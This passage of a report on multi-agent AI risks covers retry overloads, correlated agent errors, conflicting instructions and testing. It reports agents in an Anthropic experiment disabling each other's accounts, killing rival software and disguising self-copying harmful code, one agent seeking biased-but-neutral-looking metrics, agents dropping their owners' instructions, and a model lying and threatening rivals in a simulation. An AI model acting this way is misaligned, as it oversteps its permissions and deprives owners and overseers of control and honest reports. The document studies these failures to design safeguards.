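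Habibi and Leon-Garcia gave a test application a faulty update that used a lot of processor time. In all five runs, an ordinary autoscaler raised the number of copies to its maximum of five, each running the faulty version. ARBITER restored the old version in all five of its runs, after 79 seconds on average. A different faulty update slowed responses without using more processor time. The autoscaler never reacted to it, and the application handled an average of 183 of the 400 requests sent each second. ARBITER again restored the old version every time, and the application handled an average of 398.

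The planner in those runs used fixed rules. When the researchers later gave the same ten problem summaries to three Claude models, every model chose the same repair each time. The checks rejected one of the 78 recorded proposals from language models, which would have added three extra copies when the limit was one.

These tests provide little evidence about oscillation. The experiment's software approved the repairs automatically, so nobody tested whether a human approver would have caught a bad one. ARBITER can monitor and undo only two of its four actions. In one experiment it worked alongside the autoscaler and completed all five of its repairs, but the application handled 561 requests a second, compared with 620 with the autoscaler alone. No experiment had two repair agents working on the same service. ARBITER's limit on simultaneous repairs counts only its own, so another team's repair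 agent could respond to the same slow service at the same time.

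## Overload, retries and agents that act alike

A program that gets no answer from a service usually sends its request again. Retrying works well after a brief glitch such as a dropped connection. But if the service failed because it was overloaded, every retry adds to the load, and a slowdown of a few seconds can become an outage of several hours. Language-model agents make this more likely, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices at the same time.

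### How retries multiply

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects the extra 100, and the callers retry them a second later, so the service then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200. A second after that, it rejects 300. Within a minute, retries make up more than a third of the traffic.

Suppose the number of new requests now falls to 9,000 a second. If rejecting a request takes almost no processor time, the service works through the retries in a few seconds. But if it takes more, the service may complete fewer than 9,000 requests a second, and the overload continues.

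Retries also multiply when a request passes through several programs. Suppose a web page calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which queries a database. If the page and both servers each make up to four attempts, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives a similar example, in which five layers with three attempts each multiply the load by 243.

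An agent can add another layer of retries. Its tools may already retry automatically, and when they return an error, the model may call them again. If three lower layers turn one call into 64 attempts, four calls by the model would produce 256. Google and AWS advise against retrying at several layers, but an agent's owner may not know how many layers below the agent retry.

Long timeouts can also cause an overload. In another of Google's examples, a service has 1,000 threads, each of which handles one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second and each takes a tenth of a second, so only 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests, or 50 a second, start to hang until they time out after 100 seconds. These would occupy 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, far more than the service has, so about 80% of all requests fail. An owner who sets a long timeout because an agent doesn't need a quick answer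 can therefore slow down everyone else.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for these outages. A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger is gone because the system's own reactions sustain it. Before the failure, the system works normally but is in a vulnerable state, where a large enough shock can push it into an overload from which it doesn't recover by itself.

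Companies often run systems in a vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores copies of common answers, handles 90% of requests, so the company can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

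*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a system gets stuck. A server can process 35 messages per time step and normally receives 30. Callers resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps.

A rough calculation with these numbers shows why the size of the surge matters. If the surge leaves 100 messages in the queue, a new request waits about three steps, no caller retries, and the server uses its spare capacity to clear the backlog in 20 steps. If it leaves 200 messages, a new request waits nearly six steps, so its caller sends a second copy before the answer arrives. The server then receives about 60 messages per step, the queue grows by 25 per step even though the surge is over, and much of the server's work goes to requests it has already answered.

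Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to a cycle of components, each of which disrupts the next while acting to restore normal operation. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, no metastable failure can occur without such a cycle. The result can be something other than overload, as at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept oscillating.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and studied 22 cases, 21 of which came from public sources, at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Engineers ended over 55% of the failures by dropping or limiting requests. That figure partly reflects how the researchers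 searched, because they treated this remedy as one sign of a metastable failure.

Newer research tries to find these weaknesses before they cause an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, a bug disrupted Google Cloud, Gmail and many other Google services worldwide. The bug was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each incoming request is authorized and within its quota. Restarting servers then delayed the recovery, according to Google's postmortem, which Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces.

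1. On May 29, Google added code for a new quota check. The code couldn't handle missing values, but the gradual rollout didn't expose this because no policy used the new check yet.
2. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, a new policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds.
3. Service Control tried to read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.
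4. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40.
5. In larger regions such as us-central1, many copies of Service Control restarted at once. They all read from the same database, which became overloaded.

Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer before retrying after every failure and varies the wait at random. Engineers had to limit how many copies of Service Control started at a time and send some traffic to other databases. Recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to Google (2025), the other regions had recovered by 12:48 PM and the incident ended at 1:49 PM.

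The overload continued after engineers removed the bug's trigger, as it did with the expiring server leases in the DynamoDB outage. The postmortem doesn't call this a metastable failure, though, and the database might eventually have recovered without help. A company that restarts all its agents after an outage could cause a similar surge, since many of them would begin by reading the same records.

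Retries can also worsen an overload without making it permanent. Google Cloud (2026) describes an outage on August 20, 2026, when fiber-optic maintenance reduced the network capacity between data centers in the us-west1 region. Automatic rerouting failed, and retries added to the congestion. Most services recovered after 2 hours and 22 minutes, once engineers had moved traffic elsewhere and restored the lost capacity.

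### Agents that flooded a job queue

Agents can overload a system even when nothing has failed. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a reason to ask so often. Suppose ten agents compete for every free place and each asks at the same rate, so each gets a tenth of the places. If only one agent doubles its rate, it gets two elevenths, about 18%. But if all ten double their rates, each still gets a tenth, and the system has to handle twice as many requests.

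Ordinary retry limits might not have prevented this. Engineers can build a limit into a company's standard software, but an agent that writes its own polling program may bypass it. The program also runs at machine speed, even if the agent itself works slowly. Anthropic's post doesn't state how many jobs the system could have accepted under orderly conditions, so it isn't clear how much capacity the flood wasted.

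### Why agents make the same choice

Agents show correlated behavior when many of them make similar choices because they share a model, instructions or data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Two agents with the same model and similar inputs get similar probabilities. If one option has a probability of 60%, most agents will choose it despite the randomness.

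In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer or a self-hosting compiler. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

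Schedules can also cause agents to act at the same time. AWS found that programs that run regular jobs often send their requests together in the first few seconds of a minute or just after midnight. Agents would also send requests together if they responded to the same alert or if their owners scheduled them all for 9 AM.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Agents in one company may still share a lot, such as an employee handbook, a customer database and service alerts.

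Letting agents see one another's choices can make them more alike. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, a few songs received far more than the rest, and a song's appeal mattered less and less. The agents followed the crowd more than people generally did, and their groups were less able to correct themselves.

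### How often different models make the same mistake

Agents may make the same mistakes even when they run on models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

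*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for models that failed the same legal question. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on numerical estimates. A few extreme questions inflated this figure, which falls to between 0.60 and 0.69 with methods that reduce their influence. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the others.

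*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. The comparison is rough, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

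### What forty similar agents are worth

Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, such as next month's sales. Their errors have variance σ², and every pair of agents has error correlation ρ. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula that splits the variance of the average into two parts:

(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first part but not the second. The formula given earlier for reports that share a source, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], follows from this split. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 agents are equivalent to 40/12.7, or about three, independent ones. However many agents the company adds, the equivalent number of independent agents can't exceed 1/ρ.

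| Correlation | Worth of 40 agents | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The same correlation makes overload more likely. Suppose 40 agents each send one request a second on average, with a standard deviation of one. If they act independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 6, and a service that allows for three standard deviations above the average needs capacity for 59 requests a second. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of agents, the standard deviation rises to about 23 and the service needs capacity for 108. A team that tests one agent and multiplies the result by 40 would miss the effect of correlation on the capacity needed.

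### When agreement helps and when it does damage

Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly the models behaved after accounting for the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs in the analysis all come from the same seven models, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

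They then ran simulated markets that mixed agents running on a single model with traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, markets with more agents had prices closer to the true value, so acting alike helped. It hurt when every agent read eight misleading comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was then five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions.

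Something similar happened in the week of August 6, 2007, when a number of successful human-run hedge funds that used computer models to pick stocks suffered unusually large losses at the same time. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who is also one of Ross's co-authors, proposed that at least one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. In their account, the sales moved prices against funds with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold to limit their losses, which moved prices further. The affected strategies recovered sharply on August 10, which fits this explanation because the underlying companies had not suddenly changed in value.

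The funds had different owners and separate software, but similar data and methods had led them to similar investments, so an investor who divided money among several of them was less protected than it seemed. Agents in one company could create the same kind of hidden risk if, for example, each team's purchasing agent chose the same backup supplier. Unless somebody compared the teams' choices, nobody would notice until the main supplier failed and the backup received all the orders at once.

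### Protections against overload and their costs

| Protection | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay | Spreads out requests that would arrive together | Slows work even when nothing is wrong |
| Retry limit | Stops repeated attempts from piling up | Some requests fail that another attempt would have saved |
| Request quota | Keeps one agent from taking all the capacity | Can leave capacity unused |
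| Load shedding | Rejects some requests early so that others succeed | Loses some work |
| Circuit breaker | Stops all calls to a failing service for a time | Blocks calls that would have succeeded |
| Model diversity | Makes agents' choices less alike | More models to test, some of them weaker |

For slow agents, random delays probably prevent the most overload for the least trouble. If 1,200 agents start at 9 AM, spreading them over ten minutes gives the service about two new tasks a second instead of 1,200 at once, and a delay of a few minutes rarely matters for routine work. Backoff without randomness helps less, because programs that failed together will wait equally long and retry together. Ordinary software should choose the delay, since agents running on the same model might all pick the same "random" number.

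Google suggests a limit such as 60 retries a minute for each running program, after which requests fail. AWS's standard software limits retries by default. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes an adaptive mode that can also delay first attempts, but recommends it only for work that uses a single resource and can tolerate delays. As with spending caps, individual limits don't control the total, so forty agents, each with Google's limit, could still send 2,400 retries a minute.

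The service therefore needs its own quotas, which also limit polling programs that agents have written themselves. Google, for example, suggests capping each client at a quarter of a server's threads. In a case like Anthropic's job queue, the system could also notify each agent when its turn comes, so that agents have no reason to keep checking.

Retries can repeat an action as well as add load. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, an agent that tries again may pay twice. The usual solution is to give each action an identifier so the service can recognize a repeat. The software around the agent should create this identifier and reuse it for the same task. Otherwise, a model that calls the tool again may produce what looks like a new payment.

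A server that can recognize retries can also process original requests first. In an example from Farahbakhsh and colleagues, this let the server recover without the long waits that backoff causes.

Load shedding works best when a server rejects requests immediately instead of letting them wait in a long queue. Google also suggests serving the newest requests first, since whoever sent the oldest ones has probably given up. But shedding code rarely runs, so it may not work when a company needs it, and complicated versions can start by mistake. Agents add another problem because an agent that receives an error may look for another route to the same database. The error message should clearly identify the problem as overload and include when to try again.

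Circuit breakers are popular, but AWS is wary of them because they switch a system abruptly between two modes, which makes it hard to test, and can lengthen recovery considerably. If many agents' circuit breakers allow calls again at the same moment, those calls may also overload the service a second time. AWS prefers to let programs retry freely until they use up an allowance, then limit their retries to a fixed, slow rate.

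Model diversity has the weakest evidence behind it. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, so switching companies removes little of the overlap. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that reviewed code, job applicants and scientific papers over several rounds. The agents' scores converged, and neither mixing models nor repeating runs with different random choices noticeably reduced the resulting risks. However, these agents reacted to one another's assessments, and separately owned agents may not see each other's work.

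Mixing models may do more to vary superficial choices such as branch names, but a company can solve that problem more simply with ordinary software that gives each agent a unique name and its own starting time.

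## Contradictory instructions and escalation

Agents that run on the same model can still work against each other if their owners give them conflicting instructions. Suppose the privacy team's agent deletes customer emails after 90 days, while the legal team's agent preserves any email that might matter in a lawsuit. When a customer sues, the privacy agent deletes the old emails, the legal agent restores them from a backup, and the privacy agent deletes them again that night.

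Let G₁ be the set of outcomes that satisfy one owner's instruction and G₂ the set that satisfies the other's. The instructions contradict each other if no outcome is in both sets:

G₁ ∩ G₂ = ∅.

Locks and version checks can't resolve contradictory instructions, because they control only the order in which agents act, and no order satisfies both owners. Some contradictions exist only in the wording. If one agent is told to delete old emails and another is told to keep them, the company probably wants to delete them except those a lawsuit requires, but neither owner wrote down the exception. Other contradictions are real, as when two teams want to rewrite the same program in different languages and the company will run only one version.

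### Why a reversal looks like sabotage

An agent whose change keeps disappearing can soon rule out a one-off glitch, and it may correctly conclude that something is undoing the change on purpose. The reversals don't show why, because a saboteur and a colleague's agent with the opposite instruction would both undo the change every time. If 1% of those who would do this in a company are saboteurs, the chance of sabotage is still 1% after the tenth reversal.

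A disguised program is better evidence. Suppose saboteurs are 50 times as likely as colleagues' agents to disguise their programs. Finding one disguised program then raises the chance of sabotage from 1% to about 34%, and a second, independent one raises it to 96%. But a colleague's agent may start hiding its programs if something keeps shutting them down, so disguise is weak evidence once a fight has begun. An agent that overlooks this may become nearly certain of sabotage because of disguises that its own attacks provoked.

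### Three agents and three programming languages

Anthropic tested such a conflict in an experiment published in August 2026 and inspired by behavior it had observed in real use. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. Each agent had instructions to rewrite the backend in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The agents had administrator rights on the shared machine and didn't know about one another at the start. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and each run lasted four hours.

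Agents running on every model quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. They disabled one another's accounts, left programs running that repeatedly shut down competing software, and disguised harmful code, some of which could copy itself, as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Outcome | Meaning |
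|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out, for example by removing their access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a settlement, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict had no resolution within the four hours |

About 118 of 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

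The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner. A truce may also come too late for a company, since customers could already have lost service while the agents attacked one another's software.

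Some agents considered that their opponents might be innocent. One Mythos Preview agent, considering whether to remove the others' access, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would make the live system unusable. In many of the truces, agents worked out that the others had different instructions. They removed their harmful code, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

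Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. This explanation fits the outcomes, but the experiment didn't isolate the ability to consider other agents' goals from other differences between the models.

The results also can't show how often such fights happen in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the conflict and gave the agents unusually broad permissions. Those two conditions rarely occur together in practice, according to the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). The researchers tested only Claude models, always using three copies of the same one. Copies might understand one another more easily, or they might all jump to the same hostile conclusion. Narrower permissions would have prevented the lockouts, but the agents could still have overwritten one another's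 code.

### Truces that drop an owner's instructions

After a truce, the owners can still choose the language if the agents stop and ask for a human. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents chose it themselves by holding a performance contest between the three languages. In one, the Rust agent expected to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely, and abandoned their owners' instructions.

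*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because two of the three owners didn't get what they had asked for. The contest may also have measured the wrong thing, because it tested speed and the teams may have chosen their languages for other reasons. One team might have chosen Go because its engineers already know it, and another might have chosen TypeScript because the company's website uses it.

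*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control failures, in which an agent doesn't act on its owner's wishes, from cooperation failures, in which agents work badly together even if each one does what its owner wants. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a highway worth 6 points and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 points on the highway or 2 on the beach road.

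Suppose each car has the same goals as its passengers. Each car does better on the highway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points each. Both cars have followed their passengers' wishes, but they would have averaged 4 points if one had taken the beach road. The contest between the Mythos 5 agents had the opposite problem. The agents cooperated, but two of them stopped acting for their owners.

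The example also shows that the best possible result may not give everyone their first choice. Both passengers would like 6 points, but no combination of routes gives them both that. Similarly, if three owners want three different languages for one backend, even a good settlement will disappoint somebody. Sourbut and colleagues measure success by the average benefit to the owners. But a company also has its own interests, such as keeping the backend cheap to maintain, and it may be right to overrule two of the teams.

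An agreement between agents therefore succeeds for the organization if somebody with authority over the owners would accept it. Agents often can't know this in advance, so the safest agreements keep the system working and leave the decision open. The performance contest would have been useful if the agents had left the Python version running and sent their owners the results as a recommendation. It would also have been fine if the owners had agreed beforehand to use whichever version ran fastest.

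Training agents to be more loyal to their owners might not solve the problem. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether 13 models would protect the person they were acting for when talking to someone with different interests. In one example, an agent selling a car fails by accepting $11,500 under pressure although the owner's minimum is $12,000. Nine models failed in less than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they also refused legitimate requests from their own side. The methods Li and Shi tried for reducing leaks of private information increased these refusals, and the methods for reducing refusals increased leaks. Their tests involved outsiders. The right amount of loyalty is even harder to set between colleagues' agents, because giving way is sometimes best for the company.

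Anderson describes a similar difficulty in training. Agents should stay on their assigned task when a group pulls them toward another, without pursuing it so eagerly that they take extreme action. When Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a business simulation. This behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

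### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia had bots with separate owners editing the same pages long before language-model agents existed. Volunteers write and run these bots to do routine work, such as fixing links and removing vandalism. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. A revert undoes an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

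Over the decade, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times for people. This was partly because bots made far more edits, a smaller share of which were reverts. But bots were more likely than people to revert each other in both directions, and some of these exchanges continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this was probably because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

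Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis with seven language editions and data up to 2016, and also looked at what the bots were trying to do. One supposed fight, which the original researchers had mentioned in interviews, concerned the article on relations between Japan and the United States. When a volunteer changed the punctuation in its title, a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to point to the new title. Another volunteer later changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the link again. DarknessBot had technically reverted Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code and doing the same job.

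Most cases were like this one. Bots had reverted other bots 561,936 times on article pages, and 93.9% of those reverts were not reverted in return. Half came more than 62 days after the original edit. Two kinds of link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the total. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were conflicts, and probably about 0.5%. Reverts between bots made up only 0.5% to 1% of the bots' edits to articles, so by the lower estimate roughly one bot edit in 20,000 to 40,000 was a conflict.

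However, the studies cover different data. The replication includes 2013, when bots removed huge numbers of links between language editions because a central database had made them unnecessary. On the English Wikipedia, reverts between bots rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, which increased the share of reverts that were routine. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed this change ended the conflict they had observed. Geiger and Halfaker had both worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia. They knew the English edition best and found nearly all their confirmed fights there, so they may have missed some elsewhere. But the Japan example is enough to show that counting reverts doesn't measure conflict.

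Some of the fights were real.

| Bots | Cause | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them | 41 back-and-forth reverts from April 2010 to October 2012 |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | A bug made CyberBot II damage references that AnomieBOT then repaired | 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days |
| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator changed the category instructions for Cydebot but not for RussBot | A short series of reverts |

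In all three cases the bots' owners didn't really disagree, and fixing a program or an instruction was enough. A fourth case was a real dispute. Mathbot's lists included links that mathematics volunteers found useful but that site guidelines discouraged, and other volunteers' bots kept replacing them. Dozens of people argued for over two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing that the public lists would follow the guidelines and the mathematicians would keep separate lists for their own work. This gave both sides most of what they wanted, which would have been impossible if one side had won outright.

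Unlike language-model agents, these bots could not invent new ways to attack each other, but they also could not recognize a conflict and stop. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept up their conflict for two and a half years, while most runs with Anthropic's newer models settled within two hours.

### Telling conflict from routine correction

Geiger and Halfaker looked for reverts that came soon after the original edit and for pairs of bots that reverted each other repeatedly on the same page. These signs help identify conflicts but aren't enough on their own. In their data, 30,642 reverts came within 180 days and belonged to a repeated exchange, but only 3,007 remained as possible conflicts after the researchers checked the bots' stated purposes. The rest, about 90%, were routine.

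A slow exchange can also be a real conflict. FrescoBot's conflict with Mathbot was slow because FrescoBot ran only every month or two. For agents that act every few minutes, a useful time limit would probably be hours or days instead of 180 days.

A better test is whether anything outside the two agents changed between reversals. Xqbot and DarknessBot edited the link only after somebody had renamed the article, so they would have stopped if people had stopped renaming it. Mathbot and FrescoBot responded to each other's edits and would have continued indefinitely. Engineers can check for this kind of loop by running two agents on a test copy in which nothing else changes. With language-model agents, they should repeat the test several times.

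The reasons programs give for their edits are useful but can be wrong. While CyberBot II was damaging references, its edit notes still described it as rescuing them. The agents in Anthropic's experiment deliberately disguised their programs. A company should therefore compare the stated reason with the change itself, and identify the agent by its login rather than by a name the agent can write.

### Visible owners, stopping rules and a human decision

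Wikipedia makes it easy to find out who is responsible for a bot. Bots normally run from their own accounts, and on the English edition a committee must approve each bot for a specific task before it edits articles. Each edit must include a note explaining its purpose. Owners must answer complaints and can lose approval if they don't.

A company could similarly label every change with the agent, its owner and its task. An agent whose work was undone could then see the label "Go migration for the payments team" and contact that team. The company could also list open tasks by the system they affect, so that three requests to rewrite one backend in three languages would stand out before any agent started. Approval doesn't catch every conflict, since both sides of the dispute over Mathbot's lists were running approved bots. Owners of language-model agents can also change their agents' instructions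 at any time, so the task on record may be out of date.

If a conflict starts anyway, a stopping rule can limit the damage:

1. Software counts how often the same two agents reverse each other's changes to the same item without a new outside event.
2. At the third reversal, it blocks both agents from changing that item and restores the last working version from before the dispute.
3. It sends both owners the two instructions and the history of changes.

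With this rule, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II could have made at most 45 reverts on their 15 pages instead of 396. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have stopped within about two months. The software needs to restore the earlier version, because if it froze the latest one, an agent could keep its change in place by writing last. The rule would interrupt some routine work, so a company may need exceptions for pairs of agents that have good reasons to update the same item regularly.

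The rule also has to cover more than edits. Anthropic's agents fought by shutting down programs and disabling accounts, which a count of file changes would miss. Removing another agent's access is serious enough to trigger a stop the first time it happens. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that stopping conditions must be outside the agents' control, since some Mythos agents used force first and made peace afterwards. An agent with administrator rights could switch the rule off, so the rule should run on a system where the agents don't have those rights.

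Finally, somebody needs the authority to decide between the owners. In many of Anthropic's truces, the agents asked for a human, which helps only if the request reaches someone who can overrule both teams. Appointing a lead agent isn't enough either. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, making one agent the CEO changed little, and *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that this agent had no power to cancel work. A coordinator with real control could have picked one language before the migration began.

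People should be able to stop the agents before deciding what they ought to do. On Wikipedia, an administrator can temporarily block a malfunctioning bot while people discuss how it should behave. A delay would do little harm in the migration case, because the company could keep using the Python version. It could do much more during an outage, so owners need to agree in advance which goal takes priority, such as keeping a service running over saving money.

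Whoever resolves the contradiction also needs to make sure both agents' instructions change. RussBot and Cydebot began reverting each other after volunteers had settled on a new category name, because the administrator who carried out the decision instructed only one of the bots.

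## Testing, tracing and organization-wide controls

Even a thorough test of one agent won't show how it affects the company's other agents if the test leaves them out. For example, a support agent that gives an unhappy customer $20 would pass its test even if four other agents had already paid the same customer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

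### Why a company can't test every combination

Forty agents form 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four. Each combination needs many runs, because a language-model agent may respond differently each time. A team needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. If each run takes five minutes, testing every pair would take 19,500 hours of running time, and testing every group of three would take 247,000.

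Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues point out that changing an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. With 40 agents, one such change means retesting 39 pairs and 741 groups of three.

Testing agents only in pairs can also miss failures. In the compensation workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated, any two of the five paying agents can together give at most $40 without approval. That equals the cap, so all ten pairs would pass, even though a third payment could exceed the cap.

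### Choosing tests from a map

Most combinations never need a test, because the agents in them share nothing. A company can find the ones that do by mapping which records each agent reads and changes, which services it calls, and which agents it can ask for help. Let R(a) be everything agent a reads and W(a) everything it changes. Agents a and b can interfere through a record only if at least one changes something the other uses:

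W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) ≠ ∅, or W(b) ∩ (R(a) ∪ W(a)) ≠ ∅.

Suppose the map for 40 agents has four shared resources.

| Resource | Agents that use it | Agents that change it | Pairs that can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 8 | 3 | 18 |
| Ticket queue | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Customer credit | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cloud settings | 4 | 4 | 6 |

That leaves at most 49 pairs, about 6% of the original 780. Running four tests, each with all the agents that use one resource, is usually even better. A test with all five paying agents can exceed the $40 cap, which no test of two agents can do. If a group test fails, smaller tests can narrow down the cause.

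The map also helps identify failures that don't involve a shared record. If requests from an employee's assistant can reach the payroll agent, testers should check what the employee can find out. A path that leads from an agent back to itself may be a feedback loop. If many agents call the same service, testers should start them all at once.

Permissions and access logs are the obvious sources for such a map, but both are imperfect. Permissions include many actions an agent never takes, while logs leave out rare actions and often omit reads. Neither shows every indirect effect. In Ford's cloud example, the load balancer and the power-saving program shared no settings, but both measured and affected the servers' load, so the map would have to include that load.

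It also shouldn't start from the connections that engineers designed. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, the Gradient Institute talked to companies and found that they rarely connect agents on purpose. The agents still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, recommends a more systematic method from accident research called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and draw which programs and people control what, using which information. For each action, they then ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the DynamoDB cleanup, deleting an old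 plan is dangerous while another program is still applying it. That is easier to see in hindsight, but engineers using STPA would at least have to consider when the deletion could be dangerous.

### Simulation and staged release

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems". A simulation needs the agents as they will run in deployment, their communication channels, the controls that will apply, and substitutes for the company's records and customers. It also has to run for a while, because an agent's choices depend on the messages and changes it has already encountered.

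They recommend four stages:

1. Simple simulations test how agents coordinate and handle trade-offs.
2. Sandbox tests use realistic conditions but keep the agents isolated from live systems.
3. A pilot lets the agents do a limited amount of real work, with extra controls and closer human supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

If the results of one stage don't match those of the previous stage, the team should find out why before going further. A successful pilot can still be misleading, because the extra supervision may hide coordination problems that appear when people supervise the agents less closely.

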